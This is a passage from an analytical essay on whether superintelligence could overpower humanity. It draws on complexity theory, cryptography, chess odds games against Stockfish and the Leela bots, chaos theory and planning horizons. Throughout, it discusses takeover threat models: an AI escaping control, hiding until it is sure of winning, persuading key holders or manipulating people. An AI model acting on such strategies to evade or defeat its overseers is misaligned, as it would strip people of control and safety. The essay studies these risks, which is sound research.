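Repetition also turns small advantages into large ones. Gwern calculates that a chess player with a 94 per cent chance of winning each game would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Even a player who wins only 55 per cent of independent games, with no draws, has about an 82 per cent chance of winning most of 100 games, and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,000.

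Gains can also compound, which counts against the fifth premise. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 7 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent, the first will be about 2.6 times as large after 50 years. But the advantage must last for gains to compound, and competitors often copy a better method once they see it. The sixth premise is doubtful because software can be both capable and numerous, as Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies suggests.

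Gwern also points out that humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. He thinks each extra neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, yet humans went to the Moon and drove many species to extinction. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out a large effect. The comparison doesn't show how much benefit another hundredfold increase would bring.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that robots trying to defeat humanity wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly. They would only need imperfect rules of thumb that are better than people's. P ≠ NP would probably limit human brains as much as computers, so it doesn't show which of the two would win.

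These replies undermine a general argument that AI will be weak, but they don't show that AI will be powerful. AI could still be weak for other reasons, such as slow experiments or a lack of data. The replies also don't show that any particular task is easy. Someone who claims that a superintelligence could design a certain drug still has to explain why designing that drug is not one of the hard cases.

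### Problems that stay hard in practice

The Reddit user lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, accepts most of Gwern's points but replies that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. One example is calculating who would win from a randomly chosen position in Go. The user wouldn't be surprised if a quantum computer the size of the galaxy failed to do this before the universe ended. A superintelligence could still beat people at Go every time, since people can't do the calculation either.

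Even approximate solutions can be hard to find. Consider a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with three alternatives that depend on different true-or-false variables. Setting the variables at random gives each condition a (1/2)³ = 1/8 chance of failing, because all three alternatives must fail, so it satisfies 87.5 per cent of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any higher fraction is as hard as solving NP-complete problems, even when some setting satisfies every condition. If P ≠ NP, no superintelligence could write a fast program that always satisfies 88 per cent of the conditions in lists that can be fully satisfied.

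OpenAI may have extended this kind of limit to many other problems. In October 2026 it published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, again if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee even slightly better results than a standard one already does. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that a checking program had accepted the proof, although apparently no human had yet understood it. These limits concern guarantees that hold in every case, so a program may do much better on the cases that come up in practice.

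### Cryptography

Codes are the best example of computational hardness protecting people from a more capable opponent, because their designers choose problems in which almost every case is hard. A common type of code uses a key of 128 bits, each either 0 or 1, which gives 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine that tested 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, and one a million times faster would still need ten million years. A defender could offset that extra speed by adding 20 bits to the key, which would take little extra computation.

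This protection depends on there being no method much better than trying every key. Nobody has proved that for any code in common use, and even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, because it would only show that some cases are hard. Adams writes that serious people are mostly not worried about strong AI making cryptography useless. His confidence looks less secure after the autumn of 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects methods found by AI to break some codes now in use. He is almost certain that AI companies have important unpublished results on cryptography, but he hasn't seen the details and warns that the rumours might be garbled. He also feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". AI could therefore confirm that hard problems exist and also show that some codes don't depend on them.

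Even when encryption is mathematically secure, attackers usually bypass it rather than try to break it. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, many of them known from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Without having to solve a hard computational problem, the agency intercepted computers in the post and hid devices in them, and tapped the private cables between Google's data centres, which carried unencrypted data.

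In their exchange on Reddit, lazygraduatestudent proposed a stronger defence. Two people could each have a device that runs only a text editor and an encryption program, with a single wire connecting the two devices. An eavesdropper would then have to break the code or get physical access to a device. Gwern answered that people make mistakes when they build such devices, and that an AI might send a drone to pick up the signals a keyboard or processor gives off. The other user replied that people would at least know what to guard against.

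Both have a point. Encryption can turn an attack that software could carry out from anywhere into one that needs a drone, a burglar or a dishonest employee, and an AI without those would fail. But encryption only protects the secrecy of a message. Even if a hard problem stops an AI from reading an encrypted file, the AI could still persuade someone who has the key to open it. Adams's proposed obstacles would have the same weakness wherever people hold the keys.

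### Questions that no program can always answer

Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case of them, even with unlimited time. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that one such problem is telling whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose that a checker could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the code of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong about D, so no checker can always be right.

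In 1953 Henry Rice published a much more general result, known as Rice's theorem. If a property concerns the results a program produces, such as "never outputs a password", and some programs have it while others lack it, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

Because of this, a superintelligence couldn't have a method that always tells whether a program it designs will behave as it wants. For the same reason, people who want to check a superintelligence before they run it can't rely on a universal test for harmful programs, however good their computers are.

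The theorem still allows people to prove things about a particular program. A checker can also answer "don't know", and people can refuse to run any program that gets this answer. In 2009 a research team proved that the central part of an operating system, about 9,000 lines of code, met its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, and the programmers had written the code with the proof in mind. Nobody writes a modern AI system line by line this way, because training sets the billions of numbers that determine what it does.

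The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^1000 states, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever. A checker could run the machine until it stops or repeats a state, but that could take up to about 10^301 steps. A more capable checker might find a shorter proof, as AI systems have recently done in mathematics. It would still need an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has written one for "does no harm".

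## How far skill makes up for a worse starting position

An agent that calculates better than its opponent can still lose if it starts with too few resources. Chess players have long evened out differences in skill with odds games, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces. If the two players then score about equally, the missing pieces are worth about as much as the extra skill.

### An amateur against Stockfish

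In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes a series of odds games against Stockfish 14. By a rough conversion from online games, titotal's rating was about 1100, while Stockfish's was about 3549. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives titotal an expected score of about one in 1.3 million from the normal starting position.

Players usually count a pawn as one point of material, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. A full set without the king is then worth 39 points.

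| Stockfish starts without | Material, titotal to Stockfish | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 39 to 30 | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | about 50% |
| A rook | 39 to 34 | about 2% |

At queen odds, titotal lost only one game in ten, by avoiding large blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity. Equal trades increase the relative advantage. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, 39 points of material against 30 becomes 27 against 18, so a lead of 30 per cent grows to 50 per cent. Rook odds were much harder because the extra rook starts in a corner, and Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference before the rook came into play. It took titotal about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

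The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details weren't worth discussing because the superior player would win. By the same reasoning, Stockfish should beat an amateur at queen odds, but it doesn't. titotal concludes that intelligence can't overcome a large enough imbalance of resources. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they might have such an advantage. A less intelligent AI under human control might even defeat a more intelligent one that had escaped.

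The post also contains a hint that Stockfish was playing these games badly. It quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who says a handicap counts for less among weak players because they soon blunder pieces anyway. He values a knight at about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an International Master, about 600 when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds. Yet in these games, an advantage of two bishops seemed to make up for almost 2,450 points for a player rated 1100.

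### Playing for errors

The likely reason, as critics of the experiment pointed out, is that Stockfish chooses its moves by a form of minimax, which assumes the opponent will make the strongest reply. At queen odds, that reply wins whatever Stockfish plays, so the search does little to favor moves that an amateur would find difficult.

Suppose that White is losing and has two possible moves. After the quiet move, Black can win in many ways and will go wrong only 5 per cent of the time. After the trap, Black has one winning reply and loses with any other. Both moves have a value of −1 against perfect play. If Black finds the winning reply to the trap 60 per cent of the time, White's average results are:

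quiet move: 0.05 × (+1) + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9

trap: 0.4 × (+1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

The trap is much better against this opponent. It would be worse against someone who finds the reply more than 95 per cent of the time, so White needs to know how good Black is.

Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, defended a real move of this kind. The losing side could either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that began with a sacrifice. Kaufman thought giving up the rook was like resigning, while even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate with no hint that it was there.

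A player who sets traps to provoke errors also takes risks. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where always throwing paper against somebody who favours rock lets them win by switching to scissors. In a lost position the risk matters little, since careful play would lose too.

### How the Leela odds bots work

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that volunteers built using the same method as AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the result of a position, and a search uses both to look ahead. Since 2023, volunteers have adapted the program for odds games in three main ways.

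Leela Chess Zero's first attempts at playing with piece odds used a setting called contempt, which makes the program estimate its chances of a win, draw or loss as if its opponent were weaker than itself. The project's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) introduced a bot with this setting that anyone could challenge. A version for queen odds followed, and the project's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* rated it at only about 1800 in rapid games on the site's scale.

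The volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 practice games. In these games, a Leela network always played with missing pieces against a network trained to imitate people. The Leela network could therefore learn both how to play with fewer pieces and which moves people tend to miss when they have more.

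The third change was to the search. Leela's search follows one line of moves at a time and adds a new position at the end. At each step it picks the move with the highest score, which is the move's average result so far plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. It chooses the opponent's moves the same way, so the imagined opponent plays better the longer the search runs. A trap looks promising at first, but the search eventually finds the refutation and stops choosing that move.

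*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way to prevent this. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes the share of visits that each reply has received. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions and keeps searching its own moves at full strength. Suppose seven of the first ten visits went to a natural reply that loses and three to the refutation. An ordinary search would shift towards the refutation, and the value of the trap would fall towards −1. With frozen shares, the value stays at 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4.

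Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, the program won less often when it searched 20,000 positions instead of 800. It had more computation but a worse model of its opponent. This supports the critics of titotal's experiment, who thought that Stockfish's strength in normal chess was weak evidence about the best possible play at queen odds. Search-contempt also gained the bots about 150 rating points against people online.

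The bots also avoid trades, the reverse of titotal's strategy. Lichess shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square rather than exchanging it, and choosing strange pawn structures that people have little experience with. Avoiding trades helps against any opponent, not just people, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, as Kaufman (2025) points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He also thinks the odds bots are better than normal engines at odds games, even against another engine.

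### Results against strong players

Chess results depend heavily on thinking time. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means the human starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with each move. Games at about this speed are called blitz, games of 10 minutes to an hour are called rapid, and longer ones are called classical.

| Date | Opponent | Bot starts without | Human's time | Score, bot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
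| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| Late 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
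| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen (Xiong without a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

All the named opponents are grandmasters. The volunteers introduced the specially trained networks between the matches with Navara and Lenderman. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares the result against Lenderman with the record of an older engine, Komodo Dragon, which had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 knight-odds games against grandmasters.

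Benjamin's win shows how a person can resist the engine. He was 60 and rated 2473, and he had an hour per game while Leela moved almost instantly. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, says he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a known weakness of chess engines. He lost the fifth after a miscalculation, then protected his lead by twice repeating moves for a draw when he was ahead in material. The volunteers added search-contempt a month after the match.

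Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, did far worse against the improved bot. Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) reports that Nakamura won the first game but later lost ten in a row. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored only 4 per cent in 80 games, without a win. At rook odds Nakamura did better but still lost, though he had the first move in eight of the 14 games. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that moving first is worth about 100 rating points in odds chess. Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz. For very fast games, that result casts doubt on the Effective Altruism Forum essay's guess that grandmasters would beat AlphaZero if it started without its queen.

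### The Jerusalem tournament

The Jerusalem games are the best evidence about slower chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 rook-odds games, of which the Leela bot won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The players competed for prize money, and cheating was unlikely because they played mostly on real boards at a chess club. The bot ran on a home computer, played up to 12 games at once and used only as much time as it would in blitz.

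The players had an average rating of 2166. A performance rating is the rating at which the Elo formula would predict the score that a player actually got. The bot scored 18 + 8/2 = 22 points from 31 games, or 71 per cent. Solving the formula for the difference in ratings gives

400 × log₁₀(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 155

and 2166 + 155 = 2321. That is above the 2300 that the title of FIDE Master, two ranks below grandmaster, requires. On equal terms Leela's rating is above 3600, so the missing rook cost it very roughly 1,300 points.

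With only 31 games, chance could have moved the performance rating by about 100 points in either direction. The rating may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. The bot's performance rating against titled players alone was 2417. Leela Chess Zero estimates that an evenly matched opponent in classical games would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

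Every player who beat the bot at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent by Lichess' automatic measure, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The bot usually reduced its disadvantage gradually. One serious mistake by the player would then make the game close, and smaller ones after that would lose it.

Most of these figures come from people who work on the bots. Kaufman runs them on his own computers, tunes their settings and reports many of the results. He has an interest in making them look strong, but most of the games are public on Lichess, so others can check the scores. His interpretations, such as his estimates of which opponents would make a fair match, are harder to check.

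### What more time is worth

The same bot's blitz record gives a rough estimate of the value of thinking time. At rook odds against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose adjusted ratings averaged 2714, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. Over a 60-move game, a player has five minutes at 3 min + 2 s and two hours at 90 min + 30 s, a 24-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings. Each doubling of the human's time therefore lowered the bot's performance by roughly 130 points, though the estimate is imprecise because the two groups of players were very different.

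The queen-for-knight challenge showed a smaller version of the same effect. The organisers offered $300 to the first titled player with a high online blitz rating who could outscore the bot over 30 consecutive games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the bot scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so the organisers allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, lost more than he won on his first day but later took the prize. The bot's performance rating was over 100 points lower with the extra second, though part of the drop came from players getting used to the bot.

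The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that such fast games prove little, because even strong players overlook simple things in them. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) agreed that the bot would perform several hundred points worse in long games. He said he used blitz because strong players rarely agree to play long games for small prizes, and because cheating is harder to detect in long games. Kaufman, a 78-year-old grandmaster, generally loses to the queen-odds bot in blitz and beats it in rapid.

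These results also suggest how titotal would have done against a better-prepared opponent. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master (a title that requires a rating of 2400) to break even against its bot at queen odds in blitz. If slower games again lowered the bot's performance by 600 points, the break-even rating would be about 1800. A player rated 1100 would then be expected to score about 2 per cent, whereas titotal won 90 per cent of games against Stockfish. This is an extrapolation, and a player with unlimited time might do considerably better.

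### Material as a margin for mistakes

Another contributor to the discussion of the challenge pointed out that these bots cannot win, or even draw, unless the human makes a mistake. This is true by definition if the starting position is lost for the bot, as experts think it is at queen-for-knight odds. The bots' results therefore depend on how often people make mistakes and how many mistakes the extra material lets people survive.

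Suppose a game has 30 moments when the player with more material could make a serious mistake, and the chance of a mistake is the same each time. The table shows the probability that this player makes no more serious mistakes than the extra material allows.

| Chance of a mistake each time | Can afford none | Can afford one | Can afford two | Can afford three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 18% | 41% | 65% |
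| 5% | 21% | 55% | 81% | 94% |
| 2% | 55% | 88% | 98% | 99.7% |

In the table, a larger handicap moves a player to the right, while more skill or thinking time moves them down. The bots move people back up by setting problems that make them play as if they had less skill or time. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing one of the bots to playing while tired, because the player keeps blundering.

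The simple model explains why a theoretically lost position can be good in practice, and why moderately more care can reverse the result. A player who can make one mistake without losing the advantage triples the chance of keeping it by cutting the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent. The model leaves out that mistakes differ in size and that one often leads to another.

Past a certain handicap, a player can't win even if the opponent makes mistakes. A bare king can at best draw, however badly the opponent plays. Hoel's superintelligence with a king and pawns has a better chance, since a pawn that crosses the board can become a queen, but its opponent can make a great many mistakes and still win. Skill can make up for smaller handicaps, and the Leela bots have shown that it can overcome larger ones than titotal's experiment suggested.

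### What carries over to real conflict

titotal warns that the experiment says very little about what would count as a queen's advantage over a real AI. Generals have won battles despite being heavily outnumbered, and a real conflict includes secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, the imbalance could be far greater than in any chess game. An AI that people caught early might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on them for electricity and computers.

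Chess can show how a material imbalance works, but not how much skill is needed to overcome a given disadvantage in the world. A chess player can add material only by promoting a pawn, and captured pieces never join the other side. In a real conflict, the weaker side can gain resources and allies, as Cortés did in Mexico, so the starting balance matters less than how quickly each side can change it. The ability to change the balance doesn't always help the more intelligent side, because people who recognise a threat can also call on resources they weren't using.

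A chess player also can't postpone the game until the position is better. One reader of titotal's post objected that a hostile AI would hide until it was sure of winning, rather than reveal itself at its weakest. If it could hide that long, it would overcome its handicap before anyone knew there was a contest. The main dispute is whether it could, and odds games provide no evidence about this because both players see the whole board.

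Time would probably also matter differently in a real conflict, where nobody has to wait for an opponent's move. In Jerusalem the bot had to wait while its opponents thought for minutes at a stretch, and their extra time was worth hundreds of rating points. An AI that thinks faster could act many times while a government made one decision, so people would be playing something closer to blitz. This advantage would be smaller wherever both sides had to wait for slow physical work.

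The bots owe much of their success to practice. Their networks learned from hundreds of thousands of odds games against imitations of human players, though the network that Xiong faced at queen-for-knight odds had trained at rook odds. Xiong also practised beforehand by playing many fast games at full queen odds. An AI could likewise practise parts of a conflict, such as breaking into computers or persuading individuals, and it has far more examples of human behaviour to learn from than any chess bot. But it couldn't practise the whole conflict in a realistic copy of the world, and it might get only one attempt at the real one.

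People in a real conflict could also use help that the chess matches excluded. The prize rules barred anyone suspected of consulting an engine, because a player with both an engine and a large material advantage would almost certainly win. titotal had this kind of help in mind when suggesting that a weaker AI under human control might defeat a stronger one. The weaker AI would only have to make few enough mistakes to keep the advantage it starts with. But people would have to be confident that it was on their side, which isn't a concern with a chess engine.

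## Whether unpredictable systems can still be controlled

A chess player knows exactly what a move will do to the board, but an agent in the world often can't know what its actions will do, because some systems magnify errors too small to measure. In a 2023 investigation for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson concluded that no amount of intelligence can remove this limit on prediction. The main reply is that an agent can often control systems it can't predict.

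### The prediction horizon

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from this. Heninger and Johnson reply in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that any real agent knows the starting state only approximately. Approximate knowledge is enough to predict an eclipse, but not a chaotic system, in which small errors in the estimate of the starting state grow exponentially with time.

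Write ε₀ for the error in the first measurement and E for the largest error that still leaves a prediction useful. A number called the Lyapunov exponent, λ, gives the rate at which errors grow, so the error after time t is ε₀ × e^(λt). The prediction fails when this reaches E, which happens at

t = (1/λ) × ln(E/ε₀)

If errors double every 1.5 days, λ is ln 2 / 1.5 ≈ 0.46 per day. Instruments a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by ln 1000 / 0.46 ≈ 15 days. Extending it by another 15 days would take another thousandfold improvement in precision.

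A more intelligent agent might build better instruments or get more out of the ones it has, but both only reduce the initial error ε₀. The error's growth rate λ depends on the system, so greater intelligence helps only a little here, much as a faster computer helps only a little with a problem that needs twice as much computation for each unit increase in size.

### Pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between disks are at least 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

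Suppose two possible paths approach a disk a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the slope of its surface differs between the points they hit by at least d/R radians. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the next disk they are at least 2Ld/R = 5d apart, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

If a player could place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, the error in its position after 12 bounces would be 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player couldn't tell whether the ball would hit the next disk. Heninger concludes that nobody, including a superintelligence, can predict more than 12 bounces.

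He bases the atomic limit on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can know an object's exact position and exact speed at the same time. But the principle matters less for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at about a metre per second, it would allow a precision of very roughly 10^−17 metres, which raises the limit to about 22 bounces. The player gains only ten bounces from ten million times more precision. Heat also makes the atoms in the ball and the disks jiggle by far more than 10^−17 metres.

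### Weather

For weather, the simple formula is probably too optimistic because it assumes that errors of every size double equally fast. In the atmosphere, errors in small gusts and clouds grow fastest and then spread to larger patterns. If the first halving of the initial error added four days to a forecast, the second added two, the third added one, and so on, even endless halving would add only eight days. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stricter limit, which they have usually put at about two weeks.

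AI models now rival the best physics-based forecasts but haven't clearly extended how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on past weather made useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records, but current models use about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster must find a past day very similar to today, whereas neural networks learn more general patterns.

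The AI models lack the butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made the initial errors tiny, the errors did not start growing faster, whereas in physics-based models they do. They propose that this is because the training data leave out small, fast movements. A model can learn how these movements affect large patterns on average without reproducing the errors they cause.

They tested this on Pangu-Weather, an AI model with versions that use different time steps. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the one-hour version did so for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop may come from the model's own errors, which build up over 24 times as many steps for each day of forecast.

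Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the limit of weather prediction is well beyond two weeks. They took another AI model, GraphCast, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state until its forecast matched the actual weather. In 61 long forecasts for dates in 2020, those run from adjusted starting states stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

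Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. The adjustments may also cancel GraphCast's faults instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. A model that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect also may not reliably show a limit that the effect creates. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small errors may have little influence on large weather patterns. If they are right, forecasts could reach about twice as far ahead as meteorologists thought, but people don't yet know how to make them.

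Chaotic systems can still have predictable averages. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2030, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such averages better than people do, though in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably.

### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. They reason that if even a superintelligence can't predict how someone will respond, it will find it harder to control that person precisely over the long term. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story that circulates among people who worry about AI, in which a locked-up AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with everyone dead.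 No intelligence could plan such a chain, because somewhere along it the outcome would depend on a chaotic system.

The evidence for chaos is good for small parts of the nervous system but much weaker for the whole brain. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the experiments. In connected neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty about their state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Other researchers flashed a light at salamander and human retinas. Up to 9 flashes a second, the cells responded the same way to every flash. Above 9, every second response differed, above 12 the pattern repeated only every four flashes, and above 15 it became chaotic. *Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons* reports signs of chaos in a substantial share of more than 1,800 human neurons.

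Researchers disagree about whether the electrical activity of a whole healthy brain is chaotic or just noisy. The clearest case of chaos is an epileptic seizure, during which uncertainty about the brain's activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If a healthy brain behaved like this, measuring it a thousand times more precisely would extend a prediction by at most five seconds. A simulated copy of a person's brain would then soon stop matching the original, so a superintelligence couldn't use the copy to predict exactly how the person would react to a long conversation.

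Manipulation rarely needs an exact prediction. People can often guess what a friend will order in a café without knowing anything about neurons, and AI Impacts agrees that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. Manipulators also work by providing stimuli, which may make brain activity more orderly. In the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells, firing is normally chaotic but becomes regular when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. According to the science magazine Nautilus, a stimulus makes neurons fire less variably in a surprising number of species.

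In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI beat champion debaters without simulating anyone's brain. Chaos probably prevents an AI from controlling how a person's life unfolds after one conversation. But chaos is weak evidence that ordinary persuasion would fail, because the AI can repeat and adjust its attempts.

### Steering with corrections

Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They have to predict only one shot at a time, not 12 bounces, and they mostly avoid the chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually works this way. Engineers do the same when they put a vehicle on rails or design roads that keep traffic flowing smoothly.

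An agent that can't avoid chaos can correct for it. For example, a balloon's distance from its planned route might double every day unless the pilot steers. If the pilot can measure the balloon's position to within a metre, each correction leaves it up to a metre off course.

| Time between corrections | Largest distance from the route |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 metres |
| 5 days | 32 metres |
| 10 days | about 1 kilometre |
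| 20 days | about 1,000 kilometres |

A pilot who corrects the balloon's course every day can stay within two metres of the route for years, even though nobody could predict where the balloon would drift in a month without steering. More frequent corrections also need less force, because the balloon has less time to drift between them.

The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict also lets a small push have a large effect. NASA launched the ISEE-3 spacecraft to study the solar wind. Small engine firings, followed by close passes of the Moon, later changed its path so much that in 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that chaos limits a superintelligence, but not enough to stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

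### What steering requires

An agent can steer a chaotic system only while it has access to the system. AI Impacts says the agent's inputs must be of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos magnifies, and must come faster than the errors grow. For weather, this means acting at least daily. People can influence some clouds by seeding them, but nobody can yet steer a storm.

The requirements for controlling a brain depend on whether it magnifies the random motion of atoms all the way up to behaviour, which is still unknown. If it does, complete control would take precise inputs inside the skull more than once a second. If the random motion averages out at some level in between, such as the firing of neurons, an outsider might be able to do much more through sights and sounds alone.

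Steering also takes precise measurement. A butterfly might cause a storm, but it can't choose which one. NASA could use small engine firings because it knew where the spacecraft was and how gravity would act on it. A badly aimed firing would have had an equally large effect in the wrong direction.

Other agents can use the same sensitivity to push back. If the effect of a push doubles every day, an opponent who notices it at once can cancel it with an equal push, while one who waits ten days needs a push about 1,000 times as large. Cancelling it early may take little intelligence, since the opponent only has to see that something is off course. People can also become harder to predict by choosing at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. A faster agent still has an advantage, because it can make many small pushes before slower opponents notice the first.

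### Barak and Edelman on long-range planning

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use unpredictability to argue that AI is unlikely to take over by out-planning people. They compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect an AI engineer to far outperform an unaided human one, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage.

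Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further ahead. At long range, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, and plans with many branching moves and countermoves lose most of their value. They conclude that people with short-term AI tools could probably hold their own against an AI with long-term goals.

Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the general mean, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

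By that standard, intelligence wouldn't be the key to medicine either, since doctors fall far short of three. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees. AI Impacts suggests that companies may accept somewhat less intelligence in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. It adds that finding good rules of thumb can take a lot of skill, even where detailed forecasts are impossible.

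A more serious problem is that a long-term goal doesn't require long-term prediction. A chief executive who wants to lead the market in ten years can set prices this week, see what happens and change them next week. This turns a distant goal into a series of short tasks, the kind Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best.

Small advantages in such tasks add up despite the noise, as they do over a long series of chess games. Suppose an AI makes better decisions than a rival each week, but its advantage is only a tenth as large as the typical effect of luck on the result. If luck in one week doesn't affect the next, the AI would have about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 400 weeks, or nearly eight years.

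Barak and Edelman's best answer is that the human chief executive would have AI advisers too, and could make similar decisions every week. The result would depend on how much human approval slows or worsens the decisions. AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, but neither side reports a direct test.

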